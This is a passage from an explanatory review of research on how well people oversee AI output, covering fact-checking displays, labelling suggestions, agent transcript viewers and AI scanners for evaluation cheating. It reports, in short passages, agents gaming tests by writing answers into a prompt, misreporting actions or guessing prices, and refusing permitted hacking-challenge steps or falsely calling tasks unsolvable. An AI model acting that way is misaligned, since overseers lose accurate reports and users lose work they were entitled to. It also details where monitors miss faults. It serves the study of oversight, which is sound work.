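Half of the participants also read the chatbot's arguments for both answers before they questioned it. They did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but their overall advantage (73% against 69%) wasn't significant.

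In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that participants probably did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. Someone who answers the questions they know and copies the AI's answers to the rest can outscore the AI without spotting any of its mistakes, but this advantage shrinks as models become more knowledgeable.

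Recchia and colleagues also summarise a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them typically helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. An employer could therefore try to find the items on which people are still better, and ask people to review only those.

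### Verdicts or evidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this question at Google DeepMind. They collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence "accurate" or "inaccurate", and the majority verdict was treated as correct. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence, explains what the evidence implies for each claim and gives a verdict.

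The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right 75.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right on 80.6% (the paper's appendix gives 84.7%).

The AI did much worse on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. It got only 60.5% of them right, and people did better. Jain and colleagues used these sentences to compare ten displays, each shown to a separate group of about 72 people. The figures below are for individual ratings, and the 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

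| What reviewers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasons and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI's reasons and verdict tended to follow them. This helped when the AI was right, but when it was wrong they did much worse than people with no help. Adding the AI's confidence score didn't prevent this. People who saw only the evidence benefited less when the AI was right, but it didn't mislead them when it was wrong. A quotation from a reliable website can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

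The evidence display was the only one that significantly improved overall accuracy. But its lead over the display with reasons and a verdict could be due to chance, so the main reason to hide the verdict is how people did when the AI was wrong. Search results without selected evidence made almost no difference (68.7%). A "debate" display with one argument for each verdict also made almost no difference (64.9%). It contained twice as much text as any other display, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored it.

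Every kind of help also slowed people down. Reading search results or evidence added more time than several of the other displays did.

The rates in the table also suggest when showing a verdict would help. If they held for other sentences, reviewers would be more accurate with the reasons and verdict than with evidence alone once the AI was right about 74% of the time. Once it was right about 76% of the time, the AI alone would be more accurate than reviewers with either display, so a reviewer who sees the verdict would be the best choice only between those two thresholds. The rates would probably differ for easier sentences, so both thresholds are rough.

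### Dividing the work by confidence

Jain and colleagues measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and calculating what share of the valid runs agreed. If more than 62% agreed, the researchers accepted the AI's verdict. Otherwise, they used the majority vote of the human raters.

| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, individual ratings | 75.1% |
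| People alone, majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Divided by confidence, people without help | 89.3% |
| Divided by confidence, people with evidence | 91.3% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI was more accurate than using the AI alone, even when people had no help. The gain was small because people judged only 15% of the sentences. On those, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

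It is less clear that the evidence caused the further rise to 91.3%, because the people who saw it could have taken part in earlier rounds, and practice makes a difference. In a later round, people without help were right on 74.1% of the hard sentences, up from 67.3%. Dividing the work in that round gave almost the same result without help (90.3%) as with evidence (90.5%). Showing these practised raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, reduced their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Evidence may therefore help beginners most, and an employer who tests a display on new reviewers should test it again a few months later.

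As in a monitoring queue, reviewers also can't correct mistakes they never see. Based on the published figures from Jain and colleagues' study, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences where it was confident enough to skip human review. Even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only about 93.5%. Dietz warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a badly calibrated AI makes this problem worse, but more than half of the errors in Jain and colleagues' study skipped review even though the confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

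### Critiques

A critique lists particular faults, which a reviewer can check one by one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, and CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent around 50 minutes on each piece of code.

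Some contractors received CriticGPT's comments already filled in on their form and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and added them less often. The resulting reviews were more thorough than reviews people wrote alone, but not measurably more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, so people improved on the AI mostly by removing its false alarms.

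OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers as severely. This comparison makes the critiques look more useful than they are, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Reading the critique may also have swayed some contractors.

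Later results have been mixed. In a study by Jain and colleagues, evidence helped raters at first, but not after they had more practice. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, and half the participants also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its claims. The guidance gave no overall advantage. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

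### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

Reviewers may also let an error through to avoid the work of correcting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a statement above it, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." The researchers wrote these statements themselves and made some of them wrong.

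All participants could accept a suggested figure with one click. Half could also reject it with one click, while the other half had to type in the right figure to reject it. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms.

People do the same in surveys, where they learn which answers lead to extra questions and avoid them. The typing may also have helped, though the experiment didn't test this. Someone who goes back to the table for the right figure may find that the AI's figure was correct.

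The extra work didn't make people less accurate overall. They were right 68% of the time when they had to type and 66% when they didn't, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. In signal detection terms, the requirement seems to have changed people's response bias more than their sensitivity. This change still makes review worse if a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest asking one group to judge the suggestions and another to correct the rejected ones, so that nobody saves work by approving a suggestion.

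Batch labelling can create a similar imbalance. The software groups items that look alike, and the reviewer labels the whole group with one action. If one of 20 grouped replies is harmful, approving them all takes one click, while removing the harmful one means finding it first. The reviewer can then carelessly approve a harmful reply that they might have noticed if they had opened it separately.

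Beck and colleagues also found that people's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI. The more sceptical of them missed fewer errors and were more accurate, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. They point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people, might be worse at noticing its mistakes.

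Other changes had little effect. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't improve accuracy. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that people didn't settle on an early impression of the AI and stop checking.

The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the reporting rules to recognise. A better form won't help much if a reviewer doesn't know the rules. The experiment also doesn't show whether the AI's suggestions helped or harmed people overall, because everybody saw them.

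### When suggestions only add agreement

Many labelling tasks depend on interpretation, unlike checking an emissions figure, where there is a right answer. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment on interpretive labelling with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, they chose which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

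Some people worked alone. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, shown as a list below the excerpt, a list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted on the form.

| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that a majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 s | 66 to 79 s |

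Full agreement was highest, at 38%, with the highlighted labels, which took the least effort to accept. People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They weren't faster, though they spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

None of this shows that the labels became more accurate. Seeing GPT-4's list may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked, or it may have led them to adopt GPT-4's interpretation of a theme. For example, people working alone applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts, while people who saw GPT-4's list applied it to 19. A health department that relied on the assisted labels might conclude that data mattered much more to residents' decisions than the unassisted labels suggest.

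Inter-rater agreement can't show which labels are better, because reviewers who accept the same suggestion will agree with one another even if it is wrong. If a project cites high agreement as proof of quality, it may only be measuring how persuasive the suggestions were.

The problem gets worse if a developer then uses these labels to test the AI. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that were correct with the share of correct labels it found, and is 1 for a perfect result. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's labels were the same both times, so the score rose only because the labels used to judge it were closer to its own. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

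To avoid this, a developer needs a test set labelled by people who haven't seen the model's suggestions. Hiding only the source of the suggestions won't help much, since people accepted them at similar rates whether or not the list mentioned AI.

### Asking the reviewer first

A tool can also ask for the reviewer's judgment before it shows the AI's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced overreliance, but answering first does not guarantee accuracy. Recchia and colleagues' participants all answered before they spoke to the chatbot, and they still ended up wrong on 120 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong.

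Dietz proposes a narrower role for the AI. In a prototype for evaluating long AI answers, the reviewer first highlights important passages or writes notes about what a good answer should contain or avoid. A language model then rewords each note as a question and searches all the answers for matches. The reviewer can see which passages match and change the wording if the question doesn't match what they meant. The AI never suggests what matters, so the reviewer has no AI opinion to copy when deciding that. This is a sensible way to prevent anchoring, but Dietz reports no user study, and the AI doesn't point out important things the reviewer overlooks.

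Feedback during the work might supply such reminders. *LabelAId* (2024) describes a system that gives crowdworkers AI feedback as they label features of pavements, such as the ramps that let wheelchairs cross a kerb. The system raised precision, the share of people's labels that were correct, by up to 19% without slowing them down. Precision doesn't count the features people failed to label, so this result doesn't show whether they missed fewer.

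People also do the first step in AIANO, a tool for building sets of questions and answers from documents. They find and highlight the relevant passages, and a language model then drafts an answer for them to edit. In *AIANO*, Khattab, Bauer and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people to use both it and Label Studio, a common alternative. With AIANO, people's median time was 6 minutes rather than 10, they reported a lower workload, and their F1 score for finding the right documents was 0.86 rather than 0.79.

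The AI probably contributed little to the better score, because the score measured only which documents people had highlighted, and the AI wrote its drafts after they had highlighted the passages. AIANO's full-text search, which the version of Label Studio in the study lacked, is much more likely to be why people found more of the right documents. The AI may well have saved time on writing, but Khattab and colleagues didn't check whether the finished answers were correct. Testing a version of AIANO with the search but without the AI would show how much each contributed.

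## Do transcript viewers help people find things?

A search box probably helped AIANO's users find the right passage, but finding it in the transcript of an AI agent's run is much harder. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes a collection of 3,973 transcripts of agents trying to fix software bugs. The average transcript has 35,664 lines and about three million characters, which would take roughly 35 hours to read at an ordinary pace.

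Part of that length comes from the software that saves the transcript. On the same set of bugs, agents running on Claude 4 produced transcripts averaging 2,004 lines in one framework and 144,587 in another, though they took a similar number of distinct actions (60 and 46). Longer tasks can produce far more text. In a single run examined in *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), an agent researched and wrote a machine-learning paper, generating almost 13 million tokens (pieces of words), 89% of them in work delegated to helper agents.

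### How viewers shorten a transcript

Graphectory Viewer draws a transcript as a map. Each distinct command is a single node, even if the agent repeats it, and arrows show the order. The average map has about 35 nodes. Colours show whether the agent was locating the bug, changing the code or checking the result. The colour depends on context, so running the tests counts as locating the bug before an edit and as checking the result afterwards. Clicking a node opens the agent's reasoning, the command and the output for each time the agent ran that command.

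The maps are short mainly because they hide the text until someone clicks. Merging repeated commands makes them only about 15% smaller. A map can therefore help a reviewer decide which steps to open, but the reviewer still has to read those steps.

*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which gives each subtask a card with icons for the agent's actions. Larger icons mark actions that took longer, and red icons mark actions that failed. Clicking an icon leads to the original record. Before designing VibeTrace, the team interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' own summaries and preferred to see what the agents had actually done. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name, with separate tabs for the agent's activity, time use, files and terminal commands.

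Transect, a viewer from the UK AI Security Institute and the developer Meridian Labs, shows on one timeline when the agent started helpers, when a human operator sent it a message and what kind of work it was doing. A reviewer can follow any of these back to the transcript. A language model labels the kind of work in each step, so a gap in the timeline may be a labelling error. In the paper-writing run, Claude Opus 4.7 gave each of the main agent's 580 outputs a single label and labelled only two "hypothesising". Pilditch and colleagues point out that the agent may have formed few hypotheses, or Opus 4.7 may have missed some that came up during other work. Opus 4.7 labelled every output five times and chose the same label each time for 81.7% of them, but this consistency doesn't show that the labels were correct.

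Transect also labels helper agents by the instructions they received, which may differ from what they did. Someone checking whether a helper had exceeded its instructions would have to open the transcript.

### Comparisons with existing viewers

In 2026, Graphectory, VibeTrace and AgentGUI each tested whether people could answer questions about transcripts better with a new viewer than with an existing one.

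| New viewer | Existing viewer | People | Correct answers, new and existing | Time per question, new and existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphectory | SWE-agent's command-line viewer | 5 | 84% and 8% | Not reported |
| VibeTrace | OpenCode's log | 20 | 95% and 76% | 44 s and 100 s |
| AgentGUI | Hermes Dashboard | 8 | 93% and 80% | 90 s and 145 s |

Graphectory's result is the most dramatic but also the least reliable. Five participants used a command-line viewer and then Graphectory. With each, they had ten minutes to find five things in 25 transcripts, such as a command repeated at least 20 times or a piece of output longer than 20,000 characters. Together they got 2 of 25 answers right with the command-line viewer and 21 with Graphectory. Because everyone used the command-line viewer first, they had already practised the same five searches before using Graphectory, though practice is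 unlikely to explain all of such a large gain.

The bigger problem is that the searches suited the new tool, as Jyu and colleagues acknowledge. One task was to find an unusually long piece of reasoning, and Graphectory draws a bigger arrowhead where the reasoning is longer. Its map also merges repeated commands, which makes them easy to spot. A short script could find most of these targets in seconds, so the test provides little evidence about whether Graphectory helps people find problems that a script can't.

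VibeTrace's test was better balanced. Twenty people who had used coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions online, each about part of a real coding session. They saw five of the sessions in VibeTrace and five as ordinary output from OpenCode, the coding agent on which VibeTrace is built. Two versions of the questionnaire swapped the formats, so each question appeared in both. People gave 95 right answers out of 100 with VibeTrace and 76 out of 100 with OpenCode's output, and they took less than half as long with VibeTrace. Both differences were significant.

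Those sessions were excerpts, however, and VibeTrace might help more or less with a complete transcript. Some questions asked people to locate an error, which is easy when the viewer marks failed actions in red. Others asked for the root cause, which the colour alone usually doesn't reveal. The overall scores combine both kinds of question.

In AgentGUI's test, each of the eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about one run with AgentGUI and a similar number about a different run with the Hermes Dashboard. Half started with each viewer. Both viewers contained the same kinds of information, so the test mainly compared how they presented it. AgentGUI saved the most time on questions about which files the agent had produced (74 seconds) and how the agent had spent its time (59 seconds). The Dashboard gave only the time of each message, so participants had to work out durations themselves.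 AgentGUI showed durations in a chart, and all eight participants were faster with the chart.

The evidence that AgentGUI made people more accurate is weaker. Participants averaged 93% with AgentGUI and 80% with the Dashboard, a significant difference (p = 0.031), but one participant scored only 50% with the Dashboard. Without that person, the Dashboard's average would have been about 84%. After the test, Zhao and colleagues also removed one question that had no correct answer and accepted a second answer to two others. These corrections are reasonable, but they could affect the result in such a small study. Participants reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

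### Looking something up is easier than noticing a problem

Participants in these tests knew from the questions what to look for, and AgentGUI's quiz also included directions to the relevant information. A reviewer at work often has to notice a problem that nobody has mentioned. For example, in one run from AgentGUI's test, the agent had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. It broke its instructions by writing the answers to its practice questions into the prompt, then scored 100% on those questions and 42% on the real test. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether participants noticed what the agent had done.

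People who are asked "which transcript contains a repeated command?" also learn from the question that one of them does. None of the three studies measured false alarms, which matter if a viewer draws attention to harmless events. Yan and colleagues describe a user who saw three red errors in a run. Two explained why the agent had failed to produce a web page. The third came from a search tool that had briefly refused requests, and it didn't affect the result. Conversely, a harmful action that runs without an error, such as deleting the wrong folder, would get an ordinary icon.

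The tests show that a good display helps people look things up and find visible faults. But finding the right step more quickly may not make people better at judging whether the agent's result is correct.

The makers of each tool also wrote the questions, chose the existing viewer to compare it with and ran the test. They could have picked questions suited to their own tool, even without meaning to. An outside team could reduce this problem by collecting questions from working reviewers before choosing which viewers to compare.

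Surveys of users provide even less evidence about accuracy. In *TraceView*, Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked five researchers to rate a viewer that maps each of an agent's thoughts, actions and results. The median rating for "more efficient than raw logs" was 5 out of 5, but the study did not measure time taken or correct answers. Ratings of whether people could interpret the map without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. In a separate study, eight expert users gave VibeTrace a System Usability Scale score of 85.9.

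### Searching thousands of transcripts

A viewer can make one transcript easier to read, but a safety test may produce thousands. Reading a random sample will often miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in one run out of 200, someone who reads 50 transcripts has a 78% chance of seeing no cheating.

Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which the AI Security Institute developed with Meridian Labs, use AI to choose what people read. In Inspect Scout, a program called a scanner checks every transcript for one thing, such as a refusal or a missing tool. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* describes two main kinds. A keyword scanner looks for particular words, while an AI scanner works like this:

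1. The evaluator writes a question, such as whether the agent refused the task, and defines the possible answers.
2. Inspect Scout numbers the messages in each transcript and sends them to a language model with the question.
3. The model returns an answer, an explanation and the numbers of the messages that support it.
4. The evaluator opens a result and clicks a message number to read the original passage.

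Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, explain why keyword searches are often not enough. They tested agents on 40 hacking challenges, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some transcripts, they found agents declining important steps as "too dangerous". They then searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but this missed refusals that were worded differently. An AI scanner let them separate outright refusals from partial ones, in which the agent objected but still made progress, and indirect ones, in which it avoided the task without saying no.

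The message numbers are useful because language models sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. Asking the model for the relevant passage reduces these false reports and lets a person quickly check the reports that remain. But when a scanner misses something, the reviewer has no message number to click.

Docent can start from a vaguer request. The user describes a behaviour such as "cheating", and Transluce says the software helps turn this into detailed rules that an AI judge can apply. It can also group similar runs and suggest common reasons for failure. For large collections, the user can filter the runs with a database query, then have a language model read the ones that remain, which Transluce calls a "reading step".

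Finding the right passage in a transcript can change a test result. In an early demonstration, Transluce used Docent to find software packages that an agent had tried to use but that the test environment lacked. Adding them raised the share of hacking tasks that GPT-4o solved from 68.6% to 78%. The demonstration doesn't show how long a person with an ordinary viewer would have taken to find this fault.

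### Checking the scanner against human labels

Before relying on a scanner, evaluators label some transcripts themselves and compare their labels with the scanner's. Meridian Labs' *Workflow* explains how Inspect Scout calculates the scanner's precision, recall (the catch rate) and balanced accuracy. Meridian Labs' *Validation* calls these labels a "rough heuristic" for judging how changes to the scanner's instructions affect the results.

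Dubois and colleagues tested their refusal scanner on 400 examples. It had an F1 score of 0.998 and chose the correct category out of four in 99.0% of cases. The paper names GPT-5 as the scanner's model but gives the score for Claude Sonnet 4, so it isn't clear which model achieved it. One researcher labelled the examples, on the grounds that refusals are fairly objective. The paper recommends several raters for behaviours such as flattery, on which people often disagree.

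Even for refusals, the check revealed a gap in the rules. Some agents gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable, so the researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the same examples again. This is a sensible way to improve a scanner, but the final score should come from new examples, because a scanner will tend to do well on the examples its rules were adjusted to fit.

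Dubois and colleagues say that the people who label the examples should ideally not see the scanner's answers. Inspect Scout makes this advice easy to ignore, because evaluators can add labels while looking at either the transcript alone or the scanner's result. Meridian Labs describes the second way as "often very natural", but the scanner's explanation may persuade the evaluator to agree with it. A mediocre scanner could then look excellent, much as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

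Evaluators also need to read transcripts that the scanner didn't flag, since that is the only way to find the faults it missed. A small sample of these can be very misleading. In an invented example, a scanner flags 100 of 5,000 transcripts and is right about 90 of them. If 1% of the other 4,900 are also faulty, the scanner has missed 49 faulty transcripts and caught only 65% of the total.

An evaluator who labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts has about a 60% chance of finding no missed faults, which would give an estimated catch rate of 100%. If the evaluator finds one missed fault, simply counting the labels gives an estimate of 98%. But each unflagged transcript in the sample represents 98 in the collection, while each flagged one represents only two, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 48%. An estimate that one transcript can change from 100% to 48% isn't much use,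 so the evaluator needs to label far more unflagged transcripts.

### What the UK and US institutes advise

The UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* (Dubois et al.) recommends that evaluators read some transcripts by hand before building a scanner. It suggests choosing transcripts such as runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that nearly reached a limit, and cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. Evaluators can cover more transcripts by reading only the beginning and end of some, although others need a full reading. The paper also recommends splitting long transcripts before scanning them, because language models tend to overlook things in the middle of long texts.

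The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) how it has used scanners to look for agents that cheat on tests. Three language models check each transcript against a list of known kinds of cheating, with an "other" category for anything new. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, explains its decision and cites message numbers. CAISI reported cases with an average confidence of at least 5.

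CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* advises evaluators to begin with an "overzealous" scanner that flags too much. For example, it could flag every internet search, and people could then read the results and tighten the rules. False alarms take time to review, but evaluators can see and remove them, whereas missed cases stay hidden. Transcripts on which the models disagree are especially useful because they often reveal an unclear rule. CAISI also recommends storing the human labels to check later versions.

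The scanner in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) rates problems with tools from 0 to 3. A single connection error is enough for a 2, even if the agent finds another way to complete the task. Because this rule is so broad, a person reviewing the results should expect many errors that made no difference.

Scanners also need information that may not be in the transcript. CAISI's models had trouble determining whether an agent had solved the task, so the team added the official score. On hacking challenges, the models often flagged legitimate solutions as cheating, but they were much more reliable when given the intended solution. Human reviewers would probably benefit from the same information, which a viewer could easily display beside the transcript.

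### Has anyone tested the people who use these tools?

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of people using Docent or Inspect Scout. The published checks compare the scanner's labels with human ones, so they test the software but not the person reading its results. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what evaluators know about the method comes from "informal experiments and anecdotal experience". Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect, which builds on Inspect Scout, with a detailed study of one run, but they don't compare reviewers with and without it. Transluce reports that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That shows demand, but those organisations could still be missing faults without knowing it.

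A scanner with a high catch rate could make reviewers worse at finding the remaining errors. Someone who receives a list of 100 suspicious transcripts may pay little attention to the other 4,900, just as people overlooked cancers that screening software had left unmarked. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same transcripts and the same number of hours, with one group using a scanner and the other using an ordinary viewer with text search. The transcripts would need to contain seeded errors, including some that the scanner is known to miss, and the reviewers should not know what kinds of error to expect.

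## Can reviewers tell from a transcript whether the agent was right?

Better displays have helped reviewers find information in a transcript much more than they have helped them judge whether the agent's answer is correct. In two controlled tests on web-browsing agents, people worked faster and felt more confident with a new display, but neither test showed that they judged more accurately.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, ran one of those tests as the last of three studies, each with twelve participants from a large technology firm.

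### Errors people missed in the full transcript

The team first watched people use Magentic-UI, an interface for a web-browsing agent. It lists the agent's plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once and could step in at any time, but many still got a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results among finished attempts |
|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online basket | 1 of 9 |
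| List a recipe site's tuna appetisers | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The transcript listed three items as added and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child, so it estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the correct answer. The researchers were lenient and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

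Participants complained that the transcripts were long and repetitive, and some checked them only if the final answer looked unlikely. That habit can miss a guessed ticket price, which can easily produce a believable total. However, the results don't show how much the display contributed to the problem, because participants were also working on three tasks at once and changing the agent's plans.

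### Three shorter displays

For their second study, the team designed three summaries of a finished run:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, with a box around any that it repeated.
- A cited summary described the answer and how the agent had reached it, and people could click underlined phrases to see screenshots.
- A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with ticks beside those the agent had met. Below them it listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a family buying museum passes didn't want to bring guests.

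The researchers wrote all three summaries by hand and based them on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the specification showed a tick for it. The full transcript was available beside each summary.

| Display | Right about wrong answers | Right about correct answers | Mean time | Mean preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 390 s | 2.75 |
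| Cited summary | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 390 s | 2.17 |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 525 s | 2.08 |

The counts, derived from the published percentages, are small, and the difference between 9 and 15 out of 23 isn't statistically significant even if every judgment is independent. The tasks also differed between the displays.

The scoring also differed between displays. "Insufficient information" counted as a right response to both of the wrong answers in the cited summary, but to only one of the two in each of the other displays. Some people who were scored as right about a wrong answer may therefore have been unsure and not have found the error.

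### How a sensible process makes a wrong answer look right

The study is more useful for explaining why people approved wrong answers, because participants gave their reasons. The most common reason was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical" and concluded that the answer was correct.

One task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. A flowchart of the agent's steps can reveal a missing step, and one participant noticed that an agent had never checked whether reviewers had children. But a flowchart gives little sign that the agent did a step badly. It can show the agent taking all the sensible steps (finding popular hikes, opening their reviews and counting the recommendations from parents) even if the agent misread half the reviews.

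People also cited a sensible process when they approved correct answers. An agent can follow much the same steps whether it ends up right or wrong, so a sensible process is weak evidence that its answer is correct.

The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant approved a wrong answer after seeing the information they would have relied on themselves. Others didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they hadn't.

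Hiding the process doesn't easily solve the problem. Participants with the specification went back to the full transcript eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. Some found the list hard to follow because it didn't show how the agent got from one point to the next.

People may trust a plausible plan before the agent has acted on it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers scored whether each person's trust in the plan matched its quality, with 1 the best possible average. Group averages ranged from 0.75 to 0.97 on the three tasks with sound plans but from 0.03 to 0.27 on the three with flawed plans, because most people trusted both kinds.

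Letting some participants edit the plans didn't improve their trust scores. It made the sound plans slightly worse on average, though it helped on one task where the original plan was faulty.

In another task from the same study, the plan was sound, but the agent often chose a travel itinerary that didn't match the request. At most 6% of results were correct when the agent carried out the plan alone. Letting people correct each action raised this to between 22% and 23%, so more than three quarters of the results were still wrong.

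*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that some software developers likewise check an agent's plan instead of its code. This could be riskier when the AI has refined the plan. A small preliminary study, *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), suggests that people may trust a refined plan more without getting better at judging whether it works.

### Does reading the AI's reasoning help?

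A transcript usually includes the model's reasoning, which can persuade people in the same way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured the effect of this reasoning on people who couldn't easily check the answer themselves. The participants were high school graduates, in five groups of 25, who judged AI answers to physics, chemistry and maths problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment.

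| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 46% | 40% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning | 46% | 25% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 49% | 34% | 0.39 |
| Explanation of why the answer was right | 42% | 26% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% | 0.54 |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support a weaker conclusion about the full reasoning, because people who read it accepted more correct answers than the answer-only group did, but no more wrong ones.

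People who read the full reasoning and people who read two-sided arguments were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The main difference was that those who read both sides were more willing to reject an answer. That would be useful for catching errors, but the evidence is weak because, with about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the rise from 46% to 53% in wrong answers rejected is only about one standard error.

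Whether people notice a flaw in the reasoning also depends on the kind of flaw. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each saw one AI explanation of why the behaviour in a picture and its caption was or wasn't morally acceptable. The researchers had deliberately put a flaw in many of the explanations.

| Explanation | Share of people who reported an error |
|---|---|
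| Contradicted itself | 69% |
| Included an invented detail | 66% |
| Left out an important step | 39% |
| Had no deliberate flaw | 16% |

Sensitivity was about 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details, but only 0.7 for missing steps. A reader can see two statements that conflict, but has to work out what should have been there to notice a missing step. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that AI models produced on their own.

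Confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error. It didn't change how much they said they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would have missed the effect. The published estimate combines flawed and sound explanations, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report an error whether or not the explanation had one.

People who agreed with the AI's moral judgment were less likely to report an error. Agreement may have made them less critical. But the question about errors came first, so finding an error may equally have led them to disagree.

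### A better display that caught no more errors

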